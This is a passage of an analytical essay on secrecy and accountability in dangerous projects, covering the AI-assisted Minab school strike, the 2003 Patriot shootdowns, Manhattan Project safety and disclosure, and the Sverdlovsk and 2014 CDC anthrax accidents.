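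The reasons for the strike are less certain, because almost everything published about them comes from anonymous officials. The best-supported allegation, reported separately by several news organisations, is that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but it had acquired its own walls, entrances and playground years before the war. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relays Bloomberg's report that some analysts had noticed the changes but that nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. Accounts of the error still vary. A source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building was listed as a factory.

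CNN's sources made a more damaging allegation. They said the targeting software had displayed alerts that some intelligence was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the sources believe this contributed directly to the strike. No other outlet appears to have confirmed the allegation independently.

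Officials disagree most about AI's role. Bloomberg reported in September that investigators had listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes, and that Maven had recommended the site. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, and Just Security noted that officials had called an AI error unlikely. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). These accounts can be reconciled if Maven recommended the site because a human-made database listed it as a base. The software would then have passed on the database's error, and the remaining question would be whether its recommendation made reviewers less likely to check it.

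The first reviews pointed to American responsibility within a week, but on 7 March President Trump said the attack was "done by Iran", without giving evidence, according to ProPublica. Cooper's concession came 80 days after the strike. The investigating officer, a general from outside CENTCOM, submitted a report in April, and CENTCOM has held it since. As of early July, nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. That may be true, but the previous year, the same kind of review had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the general who ran the agency that wrote it later lost his job.

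### Seconds, minutes or hours per target

CENTCOM has not said how many people reviewed targets on the first day, so any estimate of the time they spent on each one needs assumptions. In exercises in 2023 and 2024 with Maven, an Army corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Suppose reviewers work 12-hour shifts, so half are on duty at any time, and spend their whole shift reviewing, with their time divided equally among 1,000 targets.

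| Reviewers on duty | Time available for 1,000 targets | Review time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| 10, with two people checking each target | 24 hours | 7 minutes per check |
| 10 | 48 hours | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 | 24 hours | 24 hours |

CENTCOM may well have had far more than ten reviewers, and they had probably seen many of the targets before. Still, as the table shows, Maven saves labour, and if commanders use the saving to hit more targets with fewer people, each target gets less human attention.

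Fourteen minutes is long enough for an internet search, which might have revealed the school, but too short to verify an old record from scratch. If that takes two hours, ten people would need more than eight days to verify 1,000 records. A commander who wanted a full list on the first day had a strong reason to override the alerts. But the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they partly set the deadline themselves. The pace also dropped afterwards. American forces hit about 13,000 targets in 38 days, which would have given the same ten reviewers an average of 42 minutes for each.

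### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army had already had fatal accidents with a fast automated system whose operators lacked the right training to supervise it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly jets in ten days and killed three airmen.

On 23 March a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. A British board of inquiry reported several causes in May 2004. The computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad for Iraq, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked a communications link that the crew could have used to check the target. The crew had completed their training, but it had focused on generic threats rather than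 on spotting false alarms.

On 2 April another battery saw what looked like a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts that an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers while the system was in automatic mode. The system fired at once and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a short summary of its own review in January 2005. It credited Patriots with destroying eight Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably a ninth. But the batteries ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, which Iraq never mounted, and was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. With about 60 batteries and 41,000 coalition flights, the radars had millions of chances to misidentify an aircraft, so even a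 tiny error rate could lead to deaths. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation can require more training because operators have to know when not to trust it. In his view, an inadequately trained crew turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system".

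The Patriot crews had a reason to hurry, because an incoming missile would have killed them if they had waited. The school at Minab was not going to move, and an extra day of checking would have meant only one fewer target for the campaign.

Disclosure was also faster in 2003. British officers announced on the day of the shootdown that a Patriot had hit the Tornado, and a public explanation followed 14 months later. The Pentagon would match that second interval if it published its explanation of Minab by spring 2027. But the Tornado crew's government was a close US ally with the access and standing to investigate, and the families in Minab have no comparable representative. Shalev reports that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

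### The military's case

Commanders have good reasons to want speed. Cooper says AI has reduced some processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits it with getting threat warnings to cockpits in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Those warnings probably saved aircrews. Speed also helps against mobile missile launchers, which can fire and drive away before a slower force finds them. It helps much less against buildings that have stood in the same place for years.

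AI might also reduce mistakes. Albergotti argues that AI could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school in public listings, which the human analysts failed to do. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a similar argument from the investigation, which found that an analyst's note about the site went unseen because military databases were not connected, and that AI could cross-check them. This is the best argument for AI in targeting, and the technology exists, but the Pentagon has to ask for it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request such features, and that AI that only copies existing work can speed up existing errors.

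The evidence so far is discouraging but thin. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports 2024 Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, against 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The models have improved a great deal since then. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after the military introduced Maven. The first Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017, which makes it hard to isolate the software's effect.

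Soon after taking office, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dramatically scaled back an office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to Michigan Public (2026). As the number of targets rose tenfold, the Pentagon therefore had fewer of the people most likely to question them.

### Who answers for the strike

Anthropic supplied a model, Palantir supplied the system and American officers gave the order, so each can shift responsibility to another. In June Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Palantir denies that its software was at fault. The officers can say that they relied on a database that others maintained. All three statements could be true, which would leave nobody accountable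 for the deaths.

Amodei's uncertainty is a safety problem as well as a defence. A manufacturer that learns how its product failed can correct it, as Boeing eventually did with MCAS, but military secrecy can keep an AI developer from learning whether its model failed.

The courts are unlikely to help families in Minab. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis air defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), because American law bars suits over combat by the armed forces and, the court held, protects their suppliers too. Under this precedent, families in Minab would probably lose a suit against Palantir even if they could prove that Maven was defective, whereas families bereaved by the 737 MAX could sue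 Boeing.

That leaves the military's own discipline, Congress and voters, and none of them can work without the facts. About two dozen Democratic senators have demanded the investigation's findings. Trump told an interviewer in July that he did not think "there can be a conclusive report".

### Limits in contracts and treaties

AI companies have tried to limit military use of their work. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" of Claude and to drop terms that restricted mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", which obliges defence contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged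 the designation in court, with mixed results by mid-2026.

The Pentagon's position has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. But the government did much more than take its business elsewhere. A supplier's refusal is a weak check when its competitors will take the contract. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to provide models on classified networks, and a government legal brief in June disclosed the use of Elon Musk's Grok in Project Maven, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

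It is also unclear whether Anthropic's terms would have prevented the Minab strike. They covered weapons that act without human control, and nobody has produced evidence that Maven fired anything by itself.

The same gap could appear in international law. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Maven falls outside that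 definition because a person orders each strike. To cover Maven, the drafters would have to specify how much time and information that person must have.

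## State laboratories: the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, led to the bombs that later fell near Goldsboro and Thule. It is a mixed case, because the government paid for the project, owned its plants and set its goal, but an army engineer, General Leslie Groves, commanded it, and companies did most of the building. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* names DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide among the firms whose executives met the government's advisory committee on the bomb in June 1945. DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, for a fee of one dollar, so profit explains little here. It is harder to distinguish what a state laboratory does from what any organisation does in a world war.

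### A rival that was never close

Two German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), this fear lasted among the Allies until 1944, when the Alsos mission, an intelligence team that followed the armies into Europe, examined German research. Germany made little progress toward a bomb during the war.

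In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows it is far ahead can take full precautions and still win. The United States was years ahead but did not know it until late 1944, and it did not slow down when it found out.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, because he wanted to deter Hitler from using one. Once he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that the laboratory's intelligence chief then produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. When Rotblat showed that the accusations were false, the chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife, whom he had left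 in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. Because he had to keep his reasons secret, his colleagues never heard him argue for stopping work on the bomb.

### Why the work continued

Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed. The reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the rest were content to let others decide how to use their work.

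For the people who did decide, the strongest reason was the war with Japan, which was still killing large numbers of people and which the project might end. Another was the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat wrote this down some forty years later, but Groves told a government hearing much the same in 1954, saying that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy.

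Money also gave officials a reason to finish the bomb. The project cost about $2 billion, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. Finishing the bomb would justify the spending and spare officials from having to explain an abandoned project to legislators who had never knowingly approved it.

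The physicist Niels Bohr foresaw an arms race between East and West and had proposed approaching the Soviets before the bomb was ready. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* reproduces Bohr's top-secret memorandum of July 1944 on international control of atomic energy. That September Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea and agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated. Their distrust of Stalin was reasonable, and he might well have refused, but because of the secrecy hardly anyone else could weigh the proposal.

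### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction might spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, went to Michigan to raise the question with his superior, Arthur Compton.

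Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the calculation as Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote it up in 1946. It compares two rates. Let G be the rate at which fusion adds energy to a patch of hot air, and L the rate at which the patch loses energy. The reaction can spread only if

G > L

Fusion throws out fast fragments, which heat the nuclei around them. The nuclei pass some of this heat to electrons, and the hot electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away.

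Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In the most pessimistic version, nuclei had the same large chance of reacting at every energy, although in reality their electric charges would keep slow ones apart. L still exceeded G at every temperature. The ratio L/G, which they called the safety factor, reached its minimum of about 1.6 at slightly above 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke put the real temperature of the heated air at a few million degrees.

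The amount of heated air also mattered. The fragments travel some way before giving up their energy, so they would escape from a small pocket of hot air. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a sphere about 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air to the most dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, while the bomb in the first test, Trinity, contained about six kilograms.

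Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had checked the idea in 1942 and found it "incredibly unlikely", he recalled in an interview published by Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Konopinski did more detailed work before the test. Bethe said he was certain by July 1945 and worried only that the bomb would fizzle.

Others remembered more doubt. Teller told Web of Stories that the wartime assurance had been "one in a million" and that later work reduced the risk to nothing. In October 1945 he had written to Enrico Fermi that the risks were greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had set a limit of about three chances in a million. Bethe said she had misunderstood Compton, and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes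 that many of her quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word. The number is probably worth little, because the margin was enormous if the physics was right, and the remaining danger was that everyone had overlooked something. The 1946 report mentioned "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and recommended more work.

Outsiders are most useful for catching that kind of mistake, but all the reviewers belonged to the project. Compton, the most senior of them, never saw Bethe's calculations, according to Bethe. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who studied the episode, found no evidence that the scientists raised the question with civilian leaders. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that Hitler heard about a similar fear and was "plainly not delighted". The American president could have postponed the test but apparently didn't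 know about the question. Physicists outside the project were unaware of the test.

The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman, an outsider to the project, objected as soon as he could. In March 1946, before the Navy's nuclear tests in the Pacific, he wrote to Bethe that an underwater explosion might ignite the sea. He admitted that he was no nuclear physicist, but doubted that anyone had "imagination enough" to foresee what might happen in such new territory. Groves received the letter, but there is no clear sign that it changed the tests. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory finally measured the nitrogen reaction and found it less likely than Teller's group had assumed. The researchers received no official explanation of why the data was wanted.

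### What Congress and Truman knew

Congressional leaders secretly passed $800 million for the bomb, and only seven or eight members of Congress knew what they were funding, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, explained in a memo that the money came from budgets for army engineering and for speeding up production. When the War Department wanted more, officials mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret session, with some testimony off the record. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom cites this thin oversight when questioning proposals for a government AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project.

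Harry Truman came close to finding out about the project as a senator. In June 1943 his committee on defence spending began asking about land purchases near Hanford, and Groves had Secretary of War Henry Stimson ask him to stop, according to OSTI's *Harry Truman*. Truman agreed, and nobody briefed him when he became vice president in January 1945. Being vice president did not in itself prevent someone from being told, since his predecessor, Henry Wallace, had learned about the research in July 1941, according to National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018).

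Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after Roosevelt's death made him president. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima 15 weeks later. He therefore had to decide on its use with little time to question advisers who had worked on the bomb for years.

### What Stalin knew

Stalin knew about the project before Truman's committee asked about Hanford. His best source at Los Alamos was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, who gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently passed on information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, though they had able physicists and would have built a bomb anyway.

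Groves's security officers divided information so that most workers knew only their own part, and they conducted more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). But such secrecy hinders oversight more than spying, because a spy needs only one well-placed source, while elected officials can't ask about a project they don't know exists. Secrecy seems to have kept useful information from Germany and Japan, as intended. It failed against the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered after the war, but it continued to keep Americans uninformed.

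### Two deaths at Los Alamos

The laboratory's first two fatal criticality accidents happened after Japan announced its surrender. Criticality is the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. To find out how close a piece of plutonium was to that point, physicists surrounded it with material that reflected neutrons back into it. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core by hand, at night with only a guard in the room, when he dropped a brick onto the core. He died 25 days later from the resulting burst of radiation. Newspapers reported that he died from burns.

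On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core, lowering a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over it and using a screwdriver to keep a gap open. The screwdriver slipped. Slotin died nine days later, and seven other people in the room received smaller doses of radiation. Los Alamos then stopped doing such experiments by hand and ran them by remote control.

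The laboratory's staff had learned to work this way during the war, but the war does not explain why Slotin was still doing so nine months after Daghlian's accident. The staff knew the danger and had seen a colleague die of it, but nobody outside the group had the power to forbid the experiment.

### Hanford and the Green Run

Hanford put far more people at risk, though much less severely. Making plutonium also produced radioactive iodine, which escaped through the plant's chimneys and which the human thyroid absorbs. ACHRE, a presidential committee that investigated American radiation experiments in the 1990s, reports that Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of it from 1944 to 1947. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released about 15 to 20 curies of radioactive iodine.)

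During the war DuPont proposed a practice evacuation. General Groves refused because it would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project". In 1946 a Hanford biologist, escorted by security agents, toured local farms posing as an agriculture official. He secretly took radiation readings from the animals' thyroids, telling farmers that his detector measured the animals' health.

The Green Run came three years later, after the Soviet test. The Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the air, but Hanford by then released too little radioactivity to make a good target. So on the night of 2 December 1949 the plant processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of 90 or more, with its filters off. Half of the radioactive iodine in fuel decays every eight days, so a quarter remains after 16 days and less than one part in 2,000 after 90.

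GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) puts the recorded release at about 7,800 curies of iodine, roughly twice the forecast. A later recalculation raised the estimate to about 11,000. The weather was wrong for the test, and the cloud hung over the area for days, but nobody warned the residents. Contamination on plants reached 400 times the level that Hanford allowed for continuous exposure. Two officials later disagreed about who had decided to go ahead. One said that Hanford's contractor, by then General Electric, had accepted the weather, and the other blamed the Air Force.

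They found out in February 1986, when the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages of Hanford records after requests from activists. The disclosure delay was just over 36 years, shorter than the 52 years for Goldsboro, but it limited people's choices much more, since families told at the time could have kept children indoors or changed what they ate. In 1949 Hanford's scientists did not yet know that iodine reached children mainly through milk, so even an honest warning would have been incomplete.

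The harm to health is disputed. ACHRE judged the possible effects of the Green Run too slight to distinguish from those of other causes of disease, and the release was only about 1% of Hanford's total for the 1940s. The National Park Service attributes cancers and other long-term illness among residents to the Green Run. A federally funded study of more than 3,000 people exposed as children reported in 2002 that thyroid disease was no more common among those with higher estimated doses. That result fits ACHRE's view better, but the committee had foreseen that many residents would not believe any government-funded finding, and four decades of concealment had given them reason not to.

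### The war or the organisation?

The best defence of the project is that its leaders acted reasonably on what they knew. German scientists had discovered fission, Hitler would have used a bomb, and nobody could prove until late 1944 that he would not get one. The project's scientists took the ignition question seriously and reached the right answer. Congress also soon ended the army's control through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the programme to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), from January 1947.

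The AEC's safety advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". By 1949 Hanford had cut its daily iodine emissions to a thousandth of their wartime peak. The plant, its product and its government owner had stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the war caused much of the recklessness in production.

Concealment did not decline in the same way. The AEC, a civilian agency, helped run the Green Run in peacetime. In 1954 Hanford's manager warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to close to fishing because of contamination, but Hanford did not warn the public for many years. There was a real Cold War motive for secrecy, since data on the river could have helped the Soviets estimate plutonium output. But officials also worried about public relations, and classification let them act on both concerns without saying which had mattered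 more.

Companies also hide bad news, as Boeing did with a defect that would have embarrassed it. But Boeing could not classify its emails, and investigators obtained them within about a year of the second crash. The AEC owned the plants, set their safety limits and could classify the evidence. General Electric, a private company, kept the same secrets when it worked under the AEC's rules. This secrecy seems to come more from the form of organisation than from the war. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave civilian reactors a separate regulator, but left the weapons plants under an agency that largely supervised itself.

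Publicity did more to change them. The Arms Control Association credits the 1986 documents with helping to start an unprecedented wave of scrutiny. The Chernobyl disaster two months later must have added to it. Within three years, safety concerns had closed nearly every major nuclear weapons plant in the United States.

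## State laboratories: the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and kept to that story for 13 years. In 2014 an American government laboratory may have let live anthrax out of containment, but its managers told the public within a week and published a critical review within a month. Both laboratories belonged to states, so state ownership alone cannot explain the Soviet cover-up.

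### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but permits research on defences against them. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. The treaty set up no inspections, so other governments could accuse the Soviet Union of cheating but had no right to enter its facilities to check.

Some of the work stayed with the military, at bases such as Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 km east of Moscow. From 1974 much of the rest came under Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories that posed as a civilian organisation and eventually employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. One of its institute directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described its enormous scope (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet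 biological weapons system, 1990*). American officials had accused the Soviet Union of running an illegal programme for years, but Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, conclude that even these accusations understated the programme.

### A week without a diagnosis

The spores almost certainly escaped on Monday 2 April. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later heard that one shift at Compound 19 had removed a clogged air filter and left a note asking the next shift to replace it. Several hours passed before anyone noticed that the filter was missing. Alibek was not there, and the Russian government has never explained how the spores got out. According to Dawn, the military did not tell the civilian authorities.

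The first people fell ill on 4 April. *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* (Guillemin, 2002) describes what happened in the city's hospitals. By 7–8 April, a cluster of sudden deaths among workers in one district had alarmed doctors, who feared a contagious disease. Some doctors and nurses refused to come to work. On 10 April a pathologist, Faina Abramova, recognised the signs of anthrax during an autopsy, and laboratory tests confirmed it the next day. Specialists from Moscow then took over treatment and told the staff that anthrax does not spread from person to person.

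The authorities burned meat at checkpoints, shot stray dogs and warned residents about uninspected meat. The KGB, the Soviet secret police, confiscated the hospitals' records and ordered doctors to keep silent, according to the NZ Herald.

### Why experts believed the meat story

Rumours of a germ accident reached the Western press in October 1979. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten infected meat. This was a good cover story because anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and animals south of the city had died of it in April 1979.

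Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, examined the evidence for the CIA in 1980 and doubted that the Soviet military had caused the outbreak. The intelligence came mostly from second-hand reports, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. American agencies then damaged their credibility by accusing Soviet allies of spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Meselson helped to show that the samples were bee droppings (Wade, 1994, *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*).

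In 1988 Soviet physicians toured the United States to present an account of the outbreak. They reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, and traced the outbreak to a batch of bone meal from a plant that had not sterilised it properly. They said farmers had fed the meal to their animals and sold the meat privately. Almost no children had fallen ill, they said, because families gave scarce meat to whoever did the heaviest work, and children ate inspected meat at school. They also showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called the account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks.

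A gap in medical knowledge also made the Soviet explanation more plausible. Experts thought that people who inhaled anthrax spores died within days, but people in Sverdlovsk kept falling ill for six weeks. Infected meat stored in refrigerators seemed to explain this better than a single cloud of spores. American analysts also struggled to explain the later cases and assumed that those victims had eaten infected beef.

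Meselson was wrong, but he kept asking to visit the city. The Soviet government, which was under suspicion, refused, so independent scientists had only the evidence it chose to show them.

### Yeltsin's admission and the maps

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Boris Yeltsin was president of Russia. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President Bush privately that the American accusations were right, and on 27 May he said in a newspaper interview that the KGB had admitted that "our military development was the cause". This public disclosure came just over 13 years after the outbreak. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992) reports that when Yeltsin was asked why he had not spoken earlier, he said that nobody had asked him.

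Yeltsin offered no evidence. Meselson and a team of American and Russian scientists supplied it after visits in 1992 and 1993, and published it in *Science* as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). The KGB had taken the hospital records, so the team pieced the cases together from a list of the dead that the government used to compensate families, gravestones, interviews with relatives, and autopsy notes, which Abramova had hidden from the KGB along with tissue samples. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

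About a third of the dead had lived outside the worst-affected district, so a map of the victims' homes was little help. Guillemin, a sociologist, asked the families where each victim had spent the daytime in early April. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, who were not the same group as the 66 who died. During the day, 57 of these patients had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived in it. Five victims who lived and normally worked elsewhere had been attending classes for army reservists at a base inside the strip. The classes began on 2 April, and the five went home each evening.

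The team checked weather records from the city's airport. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. During the rest of the month it did so in fewer than 2% of observations. Sheep and cattle had also died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km from Compound 19, and the first confirmed animal deaths came on 5 April. Contaminated meat could have caused a cluster in one district, but its human and animal victims would be very unlikely to line up with the wind on a single day.

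Meselson and colleagues could not determine what Compound 19 had been doing, why the spores escaped, or why none of the patients they studied was younger than 24. They estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores, while American intelligence had estimated up to 10 kg. The difference mattered because a small release could have come from defensive research, which the convention allows. But Wade asked why, in that case, the Soviet government had lied instead of explaining, and Alibek said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Russian defence officials still denied the accident in 1998.

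The death toll is also uncertain. *The sepsis model* cites an analysis that put it at about 100. Guillemin doubts that many deaths went uncounted, because the Russian government promised special pensions to victims' families in 1992 and only four new families had come forward by 1993.

### What the concealment cost

Common antibiotics work well against anthrax if patients take them early enough, and they can prevent illness in people who have inhaled spores. About 7,000 people lived in the most exposed part of the city, and a health service could treat that many in a day or two, but nobody told the doctors that people had been exposed.

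Meselson and colleagues' paper lists the first day of illness for 50 of the people who died. Thirty of them fell ill on 11 April or later, at least nine days after the leak. A warning on 3 April would have reached all 30 before they fell ill. It might not have saved them all, because spores can survive in the lungs for weeks and doctors in 1979 might have stopped the antibiotics too soon.

Even after the diagnosis, the contaminated-meat explanation led health workers to give preventive antibiotics to victims' households, who might have shared the same food. But most victims had breathed in the spores during the day, often at work, so their colleagues were in more danger than their relatives. From mid-April, clinics also offered vaccinations to more than 50,000 people. Guillemin found that suspicion of the government and the vaccine's side effects kept many away.

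The secrecy also kept useful safety information from doctors and laboratories elsewhere. The outbreak provided the first evidence that a person can fall ill as long as 43 days after inhaling anthrax, which affects how long anyone exposed to it needs antibiotics, but nobody recognised this until 1992. Laboratories handling airborne germs would also have learned from a frank report in 1979 that their safety could depend on one filter and one handwritten note. Such a report would have given little help to anyone trying to make a weapon, unlike some openly published virus research.

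### Atlanta, June 2014

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, also had an anthrax accident, in Atlanta. On 5 June 2014 a scientist treated anthrax bacteria with chemicals, tested a sample for a day, saw no growth and concluded that they were dead. Colleagues in laboratories with fewer protections then worked with the material. The scientist had meant to destroy the test plates but had trouble opening the steriliser door, so the plates went back into the incubator for another week. On 13 June a second scientist found anthrax growing on one of them. CDC (2014) acknowledged that nobody would have discovered the mistake if the door had opened.

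The agency announced the accident on 19 June, six days after it was discovered, and said up to 75 staff might have been exposed, according to PBS's *As many as 75 scientists exposed to anthrax bacteria, CDC says* (2014). It eventually advised 81 people to take antibiotics, and by 30 June it had cleared about half of them. Nobody fell ill, and later tests suggested the material the staff had handled was probably harmless.

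CDC published its review on 11 July, blaming the accident mainly on the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. It also disclosed four similar incidents in the previous decade. In one, in 2006, the same laboratory had sent out live anthrax, and the scientists in 2014 had not followed the procedures written after that incident. CDC had a conflict of interest because it helps regulate such laboratories nationwide. However, inspectors from the Department of Agriculture also investigated for two weeks and supported the laboratory's closure.

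CDC was less open internally. Some staff learned of the accident when they saw colleagues closing and decontaminating nearby rooms. That March, its influenza laboratory had also shipped a sample contaminated with a dangerous strain of bird flu. The recipients told the laboratory in May, but the agency's director, Thomas Frieden, did not hear about the contamination until July (Frieden, in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*).

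Publishing a lesson does not ensure that anyone learns it. On 22 July 2014, eleven days after the review came out, a laboratory at Stanford University received a vial of supposedly dead anthrax from the Department of Defense. The following May, CDC warned Stanford that the vial might contain live spores, according to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford University lab received live anthrax shipment* (2015). The vial was one of many the department had sent around the country.

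### State ownership, weapons work or the political system

Honesty was easier for CDC because nobody had died and its research was legal, while the Soviet government would have had to admit to 66 deaths and a broken treaty. The two accidents also differ in the purpose of the work and the political system, so other cases are needed to help show which of these differences explain why CDC was more honest.

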